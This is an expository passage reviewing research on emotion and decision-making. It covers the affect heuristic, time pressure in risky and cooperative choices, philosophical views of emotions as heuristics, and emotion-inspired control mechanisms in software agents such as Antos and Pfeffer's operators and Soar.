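The replication makes it very likely that information about risk changes how people judge benefits, but it is much less clear that feeling is the reason. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor the original researchers showed that a change in feeling produced the change in ratings. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case both scales measure a general opinion. A reader could also infer, without relying on feeling, that a closely regulated industry with few accidents is probably well run and useful.

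Risk and benefit ratings are negatively correlated even when different people give them, so the correlation can't be explained by people adjusting their second rating to fit their first. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested this with about 600 Swedish adults and 64 activities. Some participants rated only risks, some only benefits and some both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings and −0.86 when different people did.

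This result is weak evidence about the role of feeling, however, because the list ranged from cocaine, smoking and shoplifting to reading, resting and drinking water. A careful analyst with no feelings about any of these would also have found that the riskiest activities had the fewest benefits. The correlations for individual items in the timed experiment avoid this problem because they compare different people's opinions of the same item.

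Skagerlund and colleagues then gave 41 students a set of mental tests. Students who scored higher on general intelligence or on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, gave ratings of risk and benefit that were less tightly opposed. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and many people say the ball costs 10 cents when it costs 5. The link with this test weakened somewhat but remained after the researchers allowed for intelligence. Working memory showed almost no link. That would make sense if people need to distrust their first reaction more than they need the mental capacity to calculate. But with 41 students and several tests, one modest correlation could easily be due to chance.

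Feeling is only one of several shortcuts. Carlos Trujillo argued in 2018 that affect-based and cognitive heuristics complement each other when a choice is complex or people feel torn. If so, it may be hard to tell from someone's choices alone which kind they used.

### Gambling in a hurry

Raters have no money at stake, so their ratings don't show whether hurry also changes choices about money. Most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss. If quick feelings produce this pattern, hurry should strengthen it. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) tested this in four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. A typical choice was between €4 for certain and a coin toss for €10 or nothing. The researchers also offered the same choices as losses,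 and carried out one decision with real money. Some participants had seven seconds to decide, while others had to wait seven or twenty seconds before answering.

Across all four experiments, hurried participants gambled less often for gains (61% vs. 67%) and more often for losses (53% vs. 46%). The difference for losses appeared in every experiment, but the difference for gains was less consistent and disappeared in the last one.

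That last experiment included a third group, who could answer whenever they liked. They and the hurried group both gambled on losses 45% of the time, while those who had to wait did so 40% of the time. For losses, hurrying people seems to have changed nothing, but making them wait changed their choices, which suggests that most people left alone with a small gamble decide quickly anyway. The unconstrained group was also closer to the hurried group in a simple reasoning task, where participants could draw from a large bowl with more winning jellybeans but worse odds. In the hurried group, 34% chose that bowl, compared with 28% of the unconstrained group and 18% of the delayed group.

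Hurry also makes people less consistent, and this can look like a change in attitude to risk. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, asked 43 people to choose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with two seconds. The share of risky choices was 36% with more time and 40% with less. People would produce the same rise if they guessed on two trials in seven and chose as before on the rest, because guessing moves any percentage towards 50.

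The analysis estimated each person's taste for risk and consistency at the same time. Under time pressure, almost everyone became less consistent, but taste for risk did not change systematically. A second experiment, with 60 people, gave the same result. It included some pairs in which one gamble was better whatever the person's attitude to risk. Participants took the worse, riskier gamble 3% of the time when they had 30 seconds and 10% of the time under pressure. Some people may also have switched to simpler rules, such as comparing only the worst outcomes, but that did not account for the loss of consistency.

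Kirchler and colleagues also found more noise under time pressure. Depending on the experiment, between 17% and 29% of hurried participants contradicted themselves, for instance by refusing a sure €4 but accepting a sure €3, compared with 3% to 15% of those who waited. They estimated noise separately, as Olschewski and Rieskamp did, but still found a difference in attitude to losses. Random guessing could not have produced all of this difference, because it would push the rate of gambling on losses toward 50%, and in the American experiment the rate was 54% in the delayed group and 63% in the hurried one.

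Other experiments found effects in a different direction. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, Wegier and Spaniol (2015) found that 40 students took fewer risks with losses when hurried (32% against 38%). In *Tempus fugit* (2013), Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann also found more caution about losses under time pressure, but no effect for gains. Neither study made a comparison group wait, which may explain part of the difference from Kirchler and colleagues' results, but not why hurried participants became more cautious.

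The largest effect comes from a much tighter limit. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 26 students one second to choose between a sure amount and a gamble, and tracked their eyes. A student who started with 60 yuan might see the sure option as "Keep 15 yuan" on one trial and "Lose 45 yuan" on another, although both leave 15 yuan. With no time limit, students gambled on 36% of the "keep" trials and 49% of the "lose" trials. With one second, they gambled on 11% and 85%. They looked more at the gamble when they had no time limit, and more at the sure option with one second.

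If the students had been guessing, the 11% and 85% would have been closer together, so they must have been responding to the wording. This need not have involved emotion, because someone with time to take in only one word could simply follow the rule "accept a keep, refuse a lose". The result also calls for caution because the points were not worth money, and only the unhurried students were told to consider carefully and maximise their payoff. The article's figures for gambling on "lose" trials without time pressure are also inconsistent, at 49% in one analysis and 57% to 69% in another. In a second experiment, where the two options appeared half a second apart, time pressure did not reliably strengthen the effect of wording.

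The most direct test of the affect heuristic found no effect of time pressure. Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, asked 153 students in Belgium to choose between medicines with different side effects. For example, one medicine might carry a 10% risk of insomnia and the other a different risk of memory loss. Each student also chose between monetary losses with the same probabilities, where each loss equalled the amount the student had said they would pay to avoid the corresponding side effect. The students then rated how much each outcome would upset them.

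The researchers compared two rules. A student who follows the affect heuristic picks the option whose worst outcome would upset her less, however likely it is. A student who calculates multiplies each loss by its probability. When money was at stake, more than 80% of students chose as if they were calculating. When side effects were at stake, 61% of the hurried students and 62% of the unhurried ones chose as if they were using the affect heuristic. The type of loss made a large difference to students' choices, while time pressure had almost no effect.

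Philips and colleagues asked students to decide as fast as they could but set no deadline, and the hurried students still took about three seconds a choice. A stricter time limit might have had more effect. Taken with the other experiments, though, the result casts doubt on the idea that people generally switch from thinking to feeling when they are short of time. Hurry reliably makes choices noisier, but whether it also makes people rely more on feeling seems to depend on the task. The best evidence for greater reliance on feeling is still a small study of students rating alcohol and pesticides.

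### Sharing money in ten seconds

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that hurry makes people more generous. They used a public goods game, in which four strangers each receive money, say 40 cents, and decide how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone gives everything, each gets 80 cents. If one player keeps her 40 cents while the others give theirs, she ends up with a dollar and they get 60 cents each. Each cent a player gives returns only half a cent to her, so a selfish player gives nothing.

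Players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than players who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier. But many players in the hurried group missed the deadline, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 research teams that had fixed their methods and analysis in advance. In the hurried group, 66% of players took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of the other group answered too early. The table shows how much more the hurried players gave, in percentage points of their money.

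| Players included | Original experiment | 2017 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

Excluding participants can make hurry seem to affect giving when it doesn't. Suppose a third of people always decide quickly and give 70% of their money, while the rest always decide slowly and give 55%. If people are randomly assigned to a hurried or an unhurried group, both groups will give 60% on average. But if the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group for missing the deadline, that group's average rises to 70%, and hurry appears to have added 10 points. The groups are no longer comparable, because only naturally fast people remain in the hurried one.

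Including everyone avoids this, but if hurry affects only people who actually hurry, a group in which two-thirds miss the deadline will show a much smaller effect. Allowing for this does not restore the result here. The deadline and the forced wait together changed how fast roughly a quarter of players decided, so an average difference of −0.4 points implies an effect of about −1.4 points on those players, with a wide margin of error.

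A better experiment gets people to meet the deadline in the first place. Ozan Isler, John Maule and Chris Starmer did this in 2018 and found that hurried players did give more. But when Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments in 2020, they found that the overall effect of intuition on cooperation came entirely from six that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. The others showed no clear effect of time pressure or other ways of limiting thinking. People told to follow their feelings may give more because they think the experimenter wants them to.

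### When a cooperative impulse pays

Rand's explanation for the effect of hurry is interesting even if the effect is small or absent, because it suggests where quick social judgements might come from. In daily life, people usually meet again, so they benefit from cooperating. They form a habit of cooperating and carry it into a laboratory game with strangers, where it doesn't benefit them. Adam Bear and Rand turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2016.

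Pairs of agents play a game in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner a larger benefit, b. With probability p, the game is repeated. Two cooperators then earn b − c each, and if either defects, neither gains anything, because cooperation soon breaks down. With probability 1 − p, they play only once, and defecting saves an agent c. An agent relying on intuition can't tell the two games apart. It can find out which game it is in by deliberating, but this has a cost that varies randomly between encounters.

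Consider an agent that cooperates by intuition and whose partners also cooperate in repeated games. In a repeated game, deliberation would only confirm its choice. In a single game, deliberation would let it defect and save c. The chance of a single game is 1 − p, so deliberation is worth

c(1 − p)

on average, and the agent should deliberate only when the cost is lower than this. The formula is the value of computation from Russell and Wefald's Othello program, applied to a social choice.

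For example, if c is 1, b is 4 and p is 0.6, deliberation is worth 0.4. If its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent deliberates in 40% of encounters. It cooperates in every repeated game and in 60% of single games.

The threshold is right only if cooperating is the right intuition to have. An agent could instead defect by intuition and deliberate to discover repeated games, where cooperating would earn it b − c. Deliberation is worth p(b − c) to that agent. Either agent loses the cost of deliberating or the average cost of its mistake, whichever is smaller, so the better intuition is the one with the cheaper mistake. Intuitive cooperation therefore wins when c(1 − p) is less than p(b − c), which simplifies to

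p > c/b.

If b is 4 and c is 1, more than a quarter of games must be repeated. When this holds, a population of intuitive cooperators is in equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. A population that always defects and never deliberates is also in equilibrium, whatever the value of p, because a lone cooperator gains nothing from defectors even in repeated games. In Bear and Rand's simulations, with b four times c, populations evolved to cooperate once p rose above about 0.3.

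Bear and Rand concluded that evolution never favours agents who deliberate to overcome a selfish impulse. If so, hurry should increase cooperation in single games or leave it unchanged, because it in effect makes deliberation not worthwhile. Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed in 2017 that Bear and Rand's conclusion depends on how the payoff lost by deliberating varies.

Suppose that deliberating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 half the time and by nothing otherwise, and that p is 0.3. In a population that defects by intuition and cooperates only after discovering that a game is repeated, partners will cooperate in half of the repeated games. An agent that cooperated by intuition would therefore gain 0.3 × ½ × 3 = 0.45 from repeated games and lose 0.7 in single ones. Defecting is the better intuition in this population, and hurry would make its members less cooperative. Because the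 theory allows hurry to increase cooperation, reduce it or leave it unchanged, null results like the 2017 replication can't refute it. The theory does explain how acting on impulse can be a good policy for an agent that often gets individual cases wrong.

### Emotions as detectors of value

Philosophers have asked whether emotions guide valuation in general the way this impulse guides cooperation. Ronald de Sousa argued in 1987 that a person can't work out by reason alone which of countless facts to consider, and that emotions limit the search by making some of them stand out. Christine Tappolet and others go further and compare emotions to perception. On their view, fear presents something as dangerous much as sight presents something as red.

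A more modest proposal is that emotions are heuristics for detecting value. Fear responds to easily noticed cues that usually accompany danger, such as height, speed or a growl. This explains why a visitor to a tall building may be afraid on a glass floor that she knows is safe. Her fear responds to the drop, not the strength of the glass. The proposal also explains how emotions can be useful in general but badly wrong in particular cases.

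In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave an example from experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which people chose between two cars with different airbags. In the first car, the driver had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. In the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first car, even though it was nearly twice as dangerous. Anger at betrayal usually serves people well because it discourages others from betraying them, but it has no such effect on an airbag.

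The main objection is that a shortcut cannot justify the judgement it produces. Michael Brady makes a version of this objection in *Emotional Insight* (2013). If someone asks why you think a dog is dangerous, "because I'm afraid of it" is a poor answer. A good answer is that the dog is baring its teeth, which would be just as good a reason if you weren't afraid. For Brady, fear is valuable because it keeps your attention on the dog while you look for such reasons, and it can stand in for them only temporarily.

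One reply is that a shortcut can justify a belief if it has a good record. We can trust a smoke alarm without seeing flames, and we may be able to trust a fear of large growling animals, or an experienced nurse's unease about a patient, for the same reason. But the record can be hard to establish. We can check a smoke alarm by looking for a fire, and we can count deaths with each airbag, but many judgements of value have no such independent check. Selim Berker pointed out in 2009 that to call a moral intuition a misfiring heuristic, we must already know the right answer, which is often what is in dispute.

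The risk ratings show a more practical danger, which is that people can count one feeling as two reasons. Someone may oppose nuclear power because she judges its risks to be high and its benefits to be low. If both judgements came from the same feeling, she learns nothing new by weighing one against the other.

Acting as if something is true can be justified even when believing it is not. In Bear and Rand's model, an agent that has to act without deliberating does well to cooperate if most games are repeated. But its impulse to cooperate is no evidence that the current game is repeated, because it would have the same impulse in a one-shot game. Similarly, a person with two seconds to react to a growl can be right to jump back before she has good grounds for thinking the dog would bite her.

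## Software agents with emotion-like control of their goals

Herbert Simon thought that emotion is largely a mechanism for interrupting what a person is doing, as when someone abandons a phone call to jump back from a growling dog. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected in 1963 that computer programs left out, among other things, the close connection between human thinking and feeling, and the many motives people have at once. Simon answered in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) with a theory of how one limited processor could serve many goals, and argued that it would need something like emotion to do so. Designers of software agents later built versions of this idea.

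### Why a queue is not enough

Simon assumed that the mind is a serial processor, which can do only a few things at once. It can still pursue several goals by queuing them and working through them in turn. This works when the goals together need only a small part of the available time and each one arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin long enough before starvation to leave time to find food.

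A queue moves only when the current task ends, so the agent also needs rules for ending tasks. Simon gave four:

- Achievement: the agent has reached its goal, such as finding a chess move that leads to checkmate.
- Satisficing: the result is good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn.
- Impatience: the task has used up its time, and the agent may take the best option it has found so far.
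- Discouragement: the agent has tried a certain set of methods, and all of them have failed.

None of these rules requires feeling, despite the names of the last two. To apply them, a program needs only a clock and a list of methods, and chess programs of the time already had rules of this kind.

The queue fails when a goal has a deadline. Suppose a warehouse robot starts a 40-minute job at noon, with a 20-minute job waiting behind it. At 12:10 its battery sensor shows 25 minutes of charge left, and the charger is five minutes away. If charging joins the end of the queue, the robot will not be due to leave for the charger until 1:00, but its battery will die at 12:35. Sorting the queue by deadline would not help, because the robot checks the queue only when a job ends, and the current job ends at 12:40.

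A robot that can interrupt itself leaves at 12:10, charges for half an hour, and is back at work by 12:50. It finishes the two jobs at 1:20 and 1:40, each 40 minutes later than planned. It needs a process that keeps checking for urgent needs while other work goes on, either in parallel or through frequent brief checks. It must also be able to set the current job aside and later resume or abandon it.

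Simon listed three classes of urgent need that interrupt people. Sudden events in the environment, such as a loud noise, may warn of danger. Physiological needs warn that the body is running out of something, and needs such as thirst become urgent sooner because the body holds only small reserves. An association in memory can interrupt as forcefully as a noise, as when a person remembers something and suddenly feels anxious about it.

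An interruption of this kind often arouses the body, and Simon assumed that people's feelings come from that arousal. But he was mainly concerned with how the interruption changes the agent's goals. It switches the agent to a new problem, which the agent may then deliberate about in the ordinary way. In Damasio's theory, by contrast, a bodily state marks an option as good or bad.

The theory implies that emotion should fade as a situation becomes familiar. A beginner cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while a practised one can ride and talk without interruption. The theory also suggests why people are so often emotional around other people, who are the least predictable part of most environments. Simon acknowledged that it probably does not explain the intense emotion people feel when listening to music.

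An alarm that keeps sounding can also interrupt the agent's response to it, so that the agent achieves nothing. If the robot needs two minutes to switch tasks and an alarm sounds every three minutes, it will spend only a third of its time working. With a very high threshold for alarms, it would work steadily until its battery died. The theory explains why an agent needs a threshold, but not how to set one.

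### Fear, hope and boredom as changes of priority

An interrupt replaces one goal with another. A less abrupt method is to keep all the goals and change how much each one counts, as Antos and Pfeffer did in *Using Emotions to Enhance Decision-Making* (2011). Each goal of their agents has three numbers. Its value, v, is fixed. Its priority, r, can change at every step, and in their experiments ranges from 1 to 10. Its degree of achievement, d, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the agent expects to achieve the goal eventually. The agent rates its prospects by adding up, over all its goals,

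d × v × r/10.

At each step, the agent predicts how every available action would change the degrees of achievement, and takes the action with the highest total. It then observes what happens and revises its expectations. It looks only one step ahead. Its "emotions" are operators that adjust the priorities when expectations change:

| Operator | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | The expected achievement of a goal falls by at least a set amount | Raises that goal's priority |
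| Hope | The expected achievement of a goal rises by at least a set amount | Raises that goal's priority |
| Boredom | The agent's total has hardly varied for ten steps | Changes the priorities at random |
| Anger | Another agent is to blame for a setback | Raises goals that would harm that agent or undo the damage |
| Sadness | Results stay well below their usual level | Lowers high priorities and raises low ones |

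Antos and Pfeffer tested only fear, hope and boredom.

Suppose a Mars rover has two goals, staying safe and collecting samples, each with a value of 1 and a priority of 5. The ground starts to slip, and the expected achievement of staying safe drops from 0.9 to 0.6. If the rover retreats, safety will return to 0.9 but sample collection will fall to 0.4. If it keeps drilling, safety will stay at 0.6 and sample collection will rise to 0.8. The drop of 0.3 is large enough to trigger fear, which raises the priority of safety from 5 to 8.

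| Priorities | Retreat | Keep drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Before fear (safety 5, samples 5) | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 |
| After fear (safety 8, samples 5) | 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92 | 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88 |

Fear makes the rover retreat instead of drill, even though drilling is still slightly better by the fixed values of the goals. This improves the choice only if the one-step estimates leave something out. Here they probably leave out the loss of all future samples if the rover falls down a slope. If the estimates already included that loss, fear would only distort the choice. The operator is a form of heuristic valuation because it roughly corrects for consequences that the agent has no time to work out.

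### Slot machines that change by themselves

The first test was a restless bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent faces five machines, each in a good, medium or bad state. It can play one machine per round, and every machine may change state after each round, even if the agent has not played it. Finding the best strategy for such problems is intractable in general, and these agents did not know the odds.

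The emotional agent had one goal for each machine: to get a high reward from it. The agent assumed that a machine had not changed since its last play, and roughly guessed the machine's state by comparing the latest payoff with earlier ones. Antos and Pfeffer ran six variants of this agent with different thresholds for the operators, and averaged their scores so that careful tuning could not explain the result.

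Three rivals had no special knowledge. One chose at random. A reactive agent stayed with a machine until its payoff fell by more than 30%, then switched to another at random. A learning agent estimated the payoffs of each state but did not track how the machines changed. For comparison, an "all-seeing" agent knew every machine's state and payoff, and a "half-seeing" agent knew only the payoffs. Other agents followed fixed rules for how many rounds to wait before retrying a machine found in a bad state. Finding the best of these rules requires trying them all or knowing the odds in advance. The table gives the average payoff per round over 100 repetitions.

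| Agent | 30 rounds | 100 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, average of six variants | 3.64 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Random | 1.91 | 3.03 | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Reactive | 1.29 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Learning | 3.15 | 2.93 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| Best waiting rule | 5.64 | 4.46 | 4.13 | 4.16 |
| Half-seeing | 3.99 | 3.70 | 3.62 | 2.92 |
| All-seeing | 8.75 | 8.73 | 8.83 | 8.72 |

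The emotional agent outperformed all three ordinary alternatives at every length and needed very little computation. Antos and Pfeffer write that it comes close to the best waiting rule, but it earned only 65% to 76% as much.

The random agent learns nothing, so its average score should hardly depend on the number of rounds, yet it ranged from 1.91 to 3.03. That range is wider than any of the emotional agent's leads over its best ordinary rival, which were between 0.23 and 0.72. Antos and Pfeffer report that all the differences were statistically significant, and the comparison for each number of rounds may be fair if every agent faced the same machines. But the size of the lead probably depends a good deal on which machines the agents face.

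The thresholds also affected performance. Over 1,500 rounds, the six variants scored between 2.36 and 3.79, and the lowest-scoring one did no better than random choice. A designer who set the thresholds without testing them could have ended up with that variant.

The main weakness is that Antos and Pfeffer did not run the same agent with its priorities fixed at 5. That agent would still have guessed the state of each machine and favoured the ones it thought were good. Without this comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the lead came from the emotion operators rather than the rest of the design.

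### Friends, enemies and seasons

In the second test, an agent searched for food on a ten-by-ten grid, along with eight friends and eight enemies that looked identical to it. Ending a round on the same square as a friend gave it 100 health points, and ending one with an enemy took 100 away. Eating gave it 200 points, walking used 5 and running used 20. Friends, enemies and food gathered in different parts of the grid in summer and winter, and the season changed after each round with a probability of 0.02. The agent could see only the squares next to it and could not observe the season.

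The emotional agent had two goals, to avoid danger and to restore its health. After an enemy hurt it, fear raised the priority of avoiding danger, so it kept away from other creatures. After a friend helped it, hope lowered that priority, so it let other creatures approach. After 500 moves, it had more health than a random agent and three agents that followed scripts such as "pick up food when you see it and move away from other creatures". It had almost as much health as an agent that followed the calculated best policy for a simplified version of the problem, which had 144 states instead of more than eight million.

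A simple rule of caution suits this environment because enemies cluster together, so an agent that has just met one is more likely to meet another. Fear and hope let the agent remember whether its last encounter went well. The simplified problem also included this information, but the scripts, as Antos and Pfeffer describe them, do not appear to have used it. A fourth script, "avoid other creatures if the last one hurt you", might have done equally well without any priorities.

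The second test also weakens the claim that the operators carry over unchanged across environments. By the general definition, hope raises the priority of a goal whose prospects have improved. In the foraging test, hope instead lowered the priority of avoiding danger after a friendly encounter had made danger easier to avoid. The new rule is sensible, but the designers had to work it out for this particular environment.

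### Giving up on a maze

Another agent uses feelings to decide when to abandon a goal. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) describe it in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*. They built it in Soar, a general system for programming agents, and drew on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise when people evaluate how a situation bears on their goals. The agent uses eleven of the sixteen dimensions of this evaluation listed by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, including how sudden an event is, whether it helps or hinders a goal, and whether the agent can control it.

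An agent needs most of this information anyway. To decide where to look, for instance, it has to know what is sudden or relevant to its goal. Marinier and colleagues therefore argue that appraisals come from ordinary thinking and do not need a separate emotional system. Their program does add a component that combines the appraisals into an emotion with a certain intensity:

intensity = [(1 − P)(1 − D) + P × D] × average strength of the other appraisals

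Here P is how probable the agent thought its prediction was, and D is how far the outcome differed from that prediction. Suppose the agent is 90% sure the way ahead is clear, and the other appraisals average 0.6. If it finds a wall, D is 1 and the intensity is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the way is clear, D is 0 and the intensity is only 0.06, so expected events produce little emotion.

The agent also has a mood, which moves a tenth of the way towards the current emotion on each cycle and slowly fades. After five of the worst possible appraisals in a row, an initially neutral mood has moved about 40% of the way towards the worst value. Marinier and colleagues call the combination of mood and emotion the feeling. A setback produces only a mild bad feeling after a good run, but a strong one after several other setbacks.

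The agent's task was to reach a particular square in a maze. It normally did not move away from its goal, so a wall in its path could leave it stuck. When stuck, it set itself an easier subtask, such as reaching the next column in any row. While it worked on a subtask, a bad feeling could lead it to give up, and the chance of this rose steeply with the feeling's intensity. This resembles discouragement as Simon described it, except that the agent responded to a gradual build-up of bad signs instead of a fixed list of failures.

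Marinier and colleagues ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. The goal was 44 moves away in the first four and unreachable in the fifth. The first two mazes required no subtasks, and the agent never gave up in either, although the second had walls along the route that gave it more to attend to. In the third and fourth, it sometimes gave up although the goal was reachable. In the fifth, bad feelings outnumbered good ones, and the agent gave up slightly sooner than in its failed attempts at the fourth.

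The agent thus avoided searching forever, the problem Damasio's patient had with his diary. But it also abandoned mazes it could have solved, and the experiment did not compare it with an agent that gave up after a fixed number of setbacks. Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that a program could behave this way without emotions. Much of the useful information came from a simple record of whether the agent had got closer to the goal since its last subtask. In the impossible maze it had not, which made its appraisals more negative. The feeling combined that record with other signs, but a plain counter might have used the record just as well.

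### Feelings as rewards

In later work on the same system, feelings also affected what the agent learned. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) reports that using the intensity of a feeling as the reward in reinforcement learning makes learning significantly faster. Marinier's thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* (2008), develops this idea and also has the agent set its own learning and exploration rates.

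An emotion-like signal can speed up learning by giving an agent feedback before it finishes a task. An agent rewarded only at the end of a 44-move maze has to work out which moves contributed to its success, but if the signal rewards or punishes it along the way, it can learn from each move. An ordinary reward for getting closer to the goal would also do this, so the fairest comparison is between the emotion-like signal and a plain progress signal with the same information. A comparison with an agent rewarded only at the end mostly shows that frequent feedback helps.

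Extra rewards can also change what the agent is trying to achieve. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer assigns a score to every situation, and the agent's bonus for each move is essentially the change in that score. Gains and losses then cancel when the agent returns to where it started, so it cannot build up bonuses by going in circles. A feeling that depends on surprise does not generally have this property. By the intensity formula above, a success that the agent predicted with certainty has zero intensity. An agent that sought only such feelings would gain nothing from reaching its goal reliably, and might do better by keeping its predictions poor.

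Many researchers have combined emotion with reinforcement learning. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) survey agents whose emotions affect how efficiently they learn or serve as social signals to people. *Emotion-inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes internal signals that keep an agent in balance. It argues that agents trained on fixed external rewards explore poorly without frequent feedback, adapt badly when the environment changes, and need a lot of manual tuning. These are real problems, but any signal that adapts to the agent's progress might reduce them. To show that emotion is a useful model, researchers would have to compare emotional signals with adaptive signals unrelated to emotion.

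### Emotion as a by-product

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, accepted much of Simon's theory but drew a different conclusion about design. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, argues that emotions can arise from the way an agent's parts interact, without any part whose job is to produce them. He divides the human mind into three layers that operate at the same time:

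| Layer | What it does | Emotions it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds directly to what the senses detect | Being startled, freezing in terror |
| Deliberative | Considers what would happen if the agent did something | Apprehension, relief |
| Meta-management | Monitors and directs the agent's own thinking | Humiliation, infatuation, grief |

An alarm system can redirect all three layers. It has to be fast, so it recognises rough patterns and often makes mistakes, though it can learn. A filter protects deliberation from too many interruptions, and its threshold rises when the agent is busy with something urgent and difficult. This partly answers the question about thresholds that Simon left open.

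The emotions in the last row involve a partial loss of control over attention. A person who has just embarrassed herself in public may try to work but keep thinking about what happened. Only an agent that can direct its own attention can lose control of it. Sloman considers such an emotion a side effect of useful machinery, and the emotion need not be useful itself.

Sloman applies the same reasoning to Damasio's patients. Damasio had concluded from their poor decisions and flat emotions that good decisions require emotion. Sloman replies that the injury may have damaged a system for controlling attention, which people need both to manage their lives and to have certain emotions. He compares this to a computer that runs several programs at once and, with too little memory, can start "thrashing", spending most of its time moving data around and little on useful work. Damage that limited the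 computer to one program at a time would end the thrashing, along with the benefits of running several programs. This would not show that computers need to thrash, and adding memory would reduce the thrashing and make the computer work better.

The analogy shows only that Damasio's conclusion, which may still be true, does not follow from the loss of both abilities together. The two views also make different predictions. If emotion is a side effect, it should be possible to remove an emotional episode without making decisions worse, whereas decisions should suffer if emotion helps to produce them. Sloman accepts that some emotions are useful. He thinks that aggression in defence of a nest, for example, has an important biological function, and that fast alarms help any agent whose slower processes cannot keep up with events.

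He is much more critical of programs in which "fear" is just a number that triggers a certain behaviour. He writes that such programs are fine for games and teaching, but that naming a variable "fear" does not make them models of fear. Antos and Pfeffer's agent would probably count as one of these, though they say they are not trying to reproduce human emotion. They borrow a few of its functions in the hope of getting better decisions, or decisions that take less computation. That is a claim about performance, which they can test whether or not the agent has anything like fear.

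### Is it more than scheduling?

A sceptic can describe every mechanism in these agents without using the word "emotion". Fear is a rule for raising a weight when a forecast worsens, the Soar agent's mood is a running average, and Simon's interrupt is a standard part of computer operating systems. In 1973, C. L. Liu and James Layland studied a single processor running jobs that recur at regular intervals and can be interrupted. They proved that if any schedule meets every deadline, always running the job with the nearest deadline does too. A rule of this kind, which doesn't refer to emotion, would send the warehouse robot to its charger at 12:10.

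The sceptic is right about the mechanism, but the proof assumes that the processor knows how long each job takes and when it is due. A growl doesn't come with that information. Something has to judge quickly how urgent the growl is before a scheduler can place it among the agent's other tasks, and the emotional agents are attempts to make that judgement. Whether emotion is a good source of ideas for doing so is an empirical question. An agent with the emotional operators would have to perform better than the same agent without them, and better than one using simple rules based on the same information, in new environments where nobody has adjusted the operators.

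The psychologist Yaniv Hanoch proposed in 2002 that emotion aids bounded rationality in people by reducing the number of options they consider, directing their attention to the most important information, and helping them stop searching. In 2005, the economist Roberta Muramatsu and Hanoch extended this idea to "fast and frugal" heuristics, the simple decision rules that Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study. These rules have to specify where to look for information and when to stop looking, and emotions could help with both.

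The proposal fits the house seller well. She may not know the distribution of offers, but if she grows more anxious with each refusal, she will lower her price without calculating anything. Whether this helps depends on how fast her anxiety grows. Lowering the price in fixed steps worked well when waiting cost little, but was too slow when waiting cost a lot. Anxiety would be a good guide if it grew faster when waiting cost more, but it may not. The proposal explains what emotions could do for a person with limited time, but researchers still need to show that each emotion stops the search at roughly the right moment.

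Claudius Gros, a physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, proposed a different role for emotions in 2021. An intelligent agent can choose among many activities, such as playing chess or learning a language, that are hard to compare directly. Gros suggests that emotions provide abstract criteria that apply to all of them. After each activity, the agent records whether it was satisfying, challenging or boring. The agent's "character" is the mixture of these experiences it prefers. It adjusts how often it does each activity until its experience matches its character.

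Suppose an agent prefers a mixture of 50% satisfaction, 30% challenge and 20% boredom. Chess games leave it satisfied 70% of the time, challenged 10% and bored 20%. Language lessons leave it satisfied 30% of the time, challenged 50% and bored 20%. If it divides its sessions equally between the two, it gets the mixture it prefers. An agent that maximised only satisfaction would play chess all the time.

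This lets the agent choose between activities without first working out how much a chess game is worth in language lessons. But the designer has to choose the character, and an agent could match it perfectly while doing nothing useful for anyone else. The method is also slow, because the agent has to try each activity many times before it can predict the mixture of experiences. It could help an agent decide how to spend a month, but an agent with a few seconds to respond to an unfamiliar danger would still need an alarm.

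## Learned value functions: chess without search and the comparison with emotion

Antos and Pfeffer had to write their agents' rules for fear and hope by hand. A program can instead learn a value function, which estimates how good each situation is, from its own experience or from a slower program, and use those estimates when it has to act. Chess is good for measuring how much deliberation a learned value function can replace, because a program can play with or without searching ahead.

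### Learning from the next estimate

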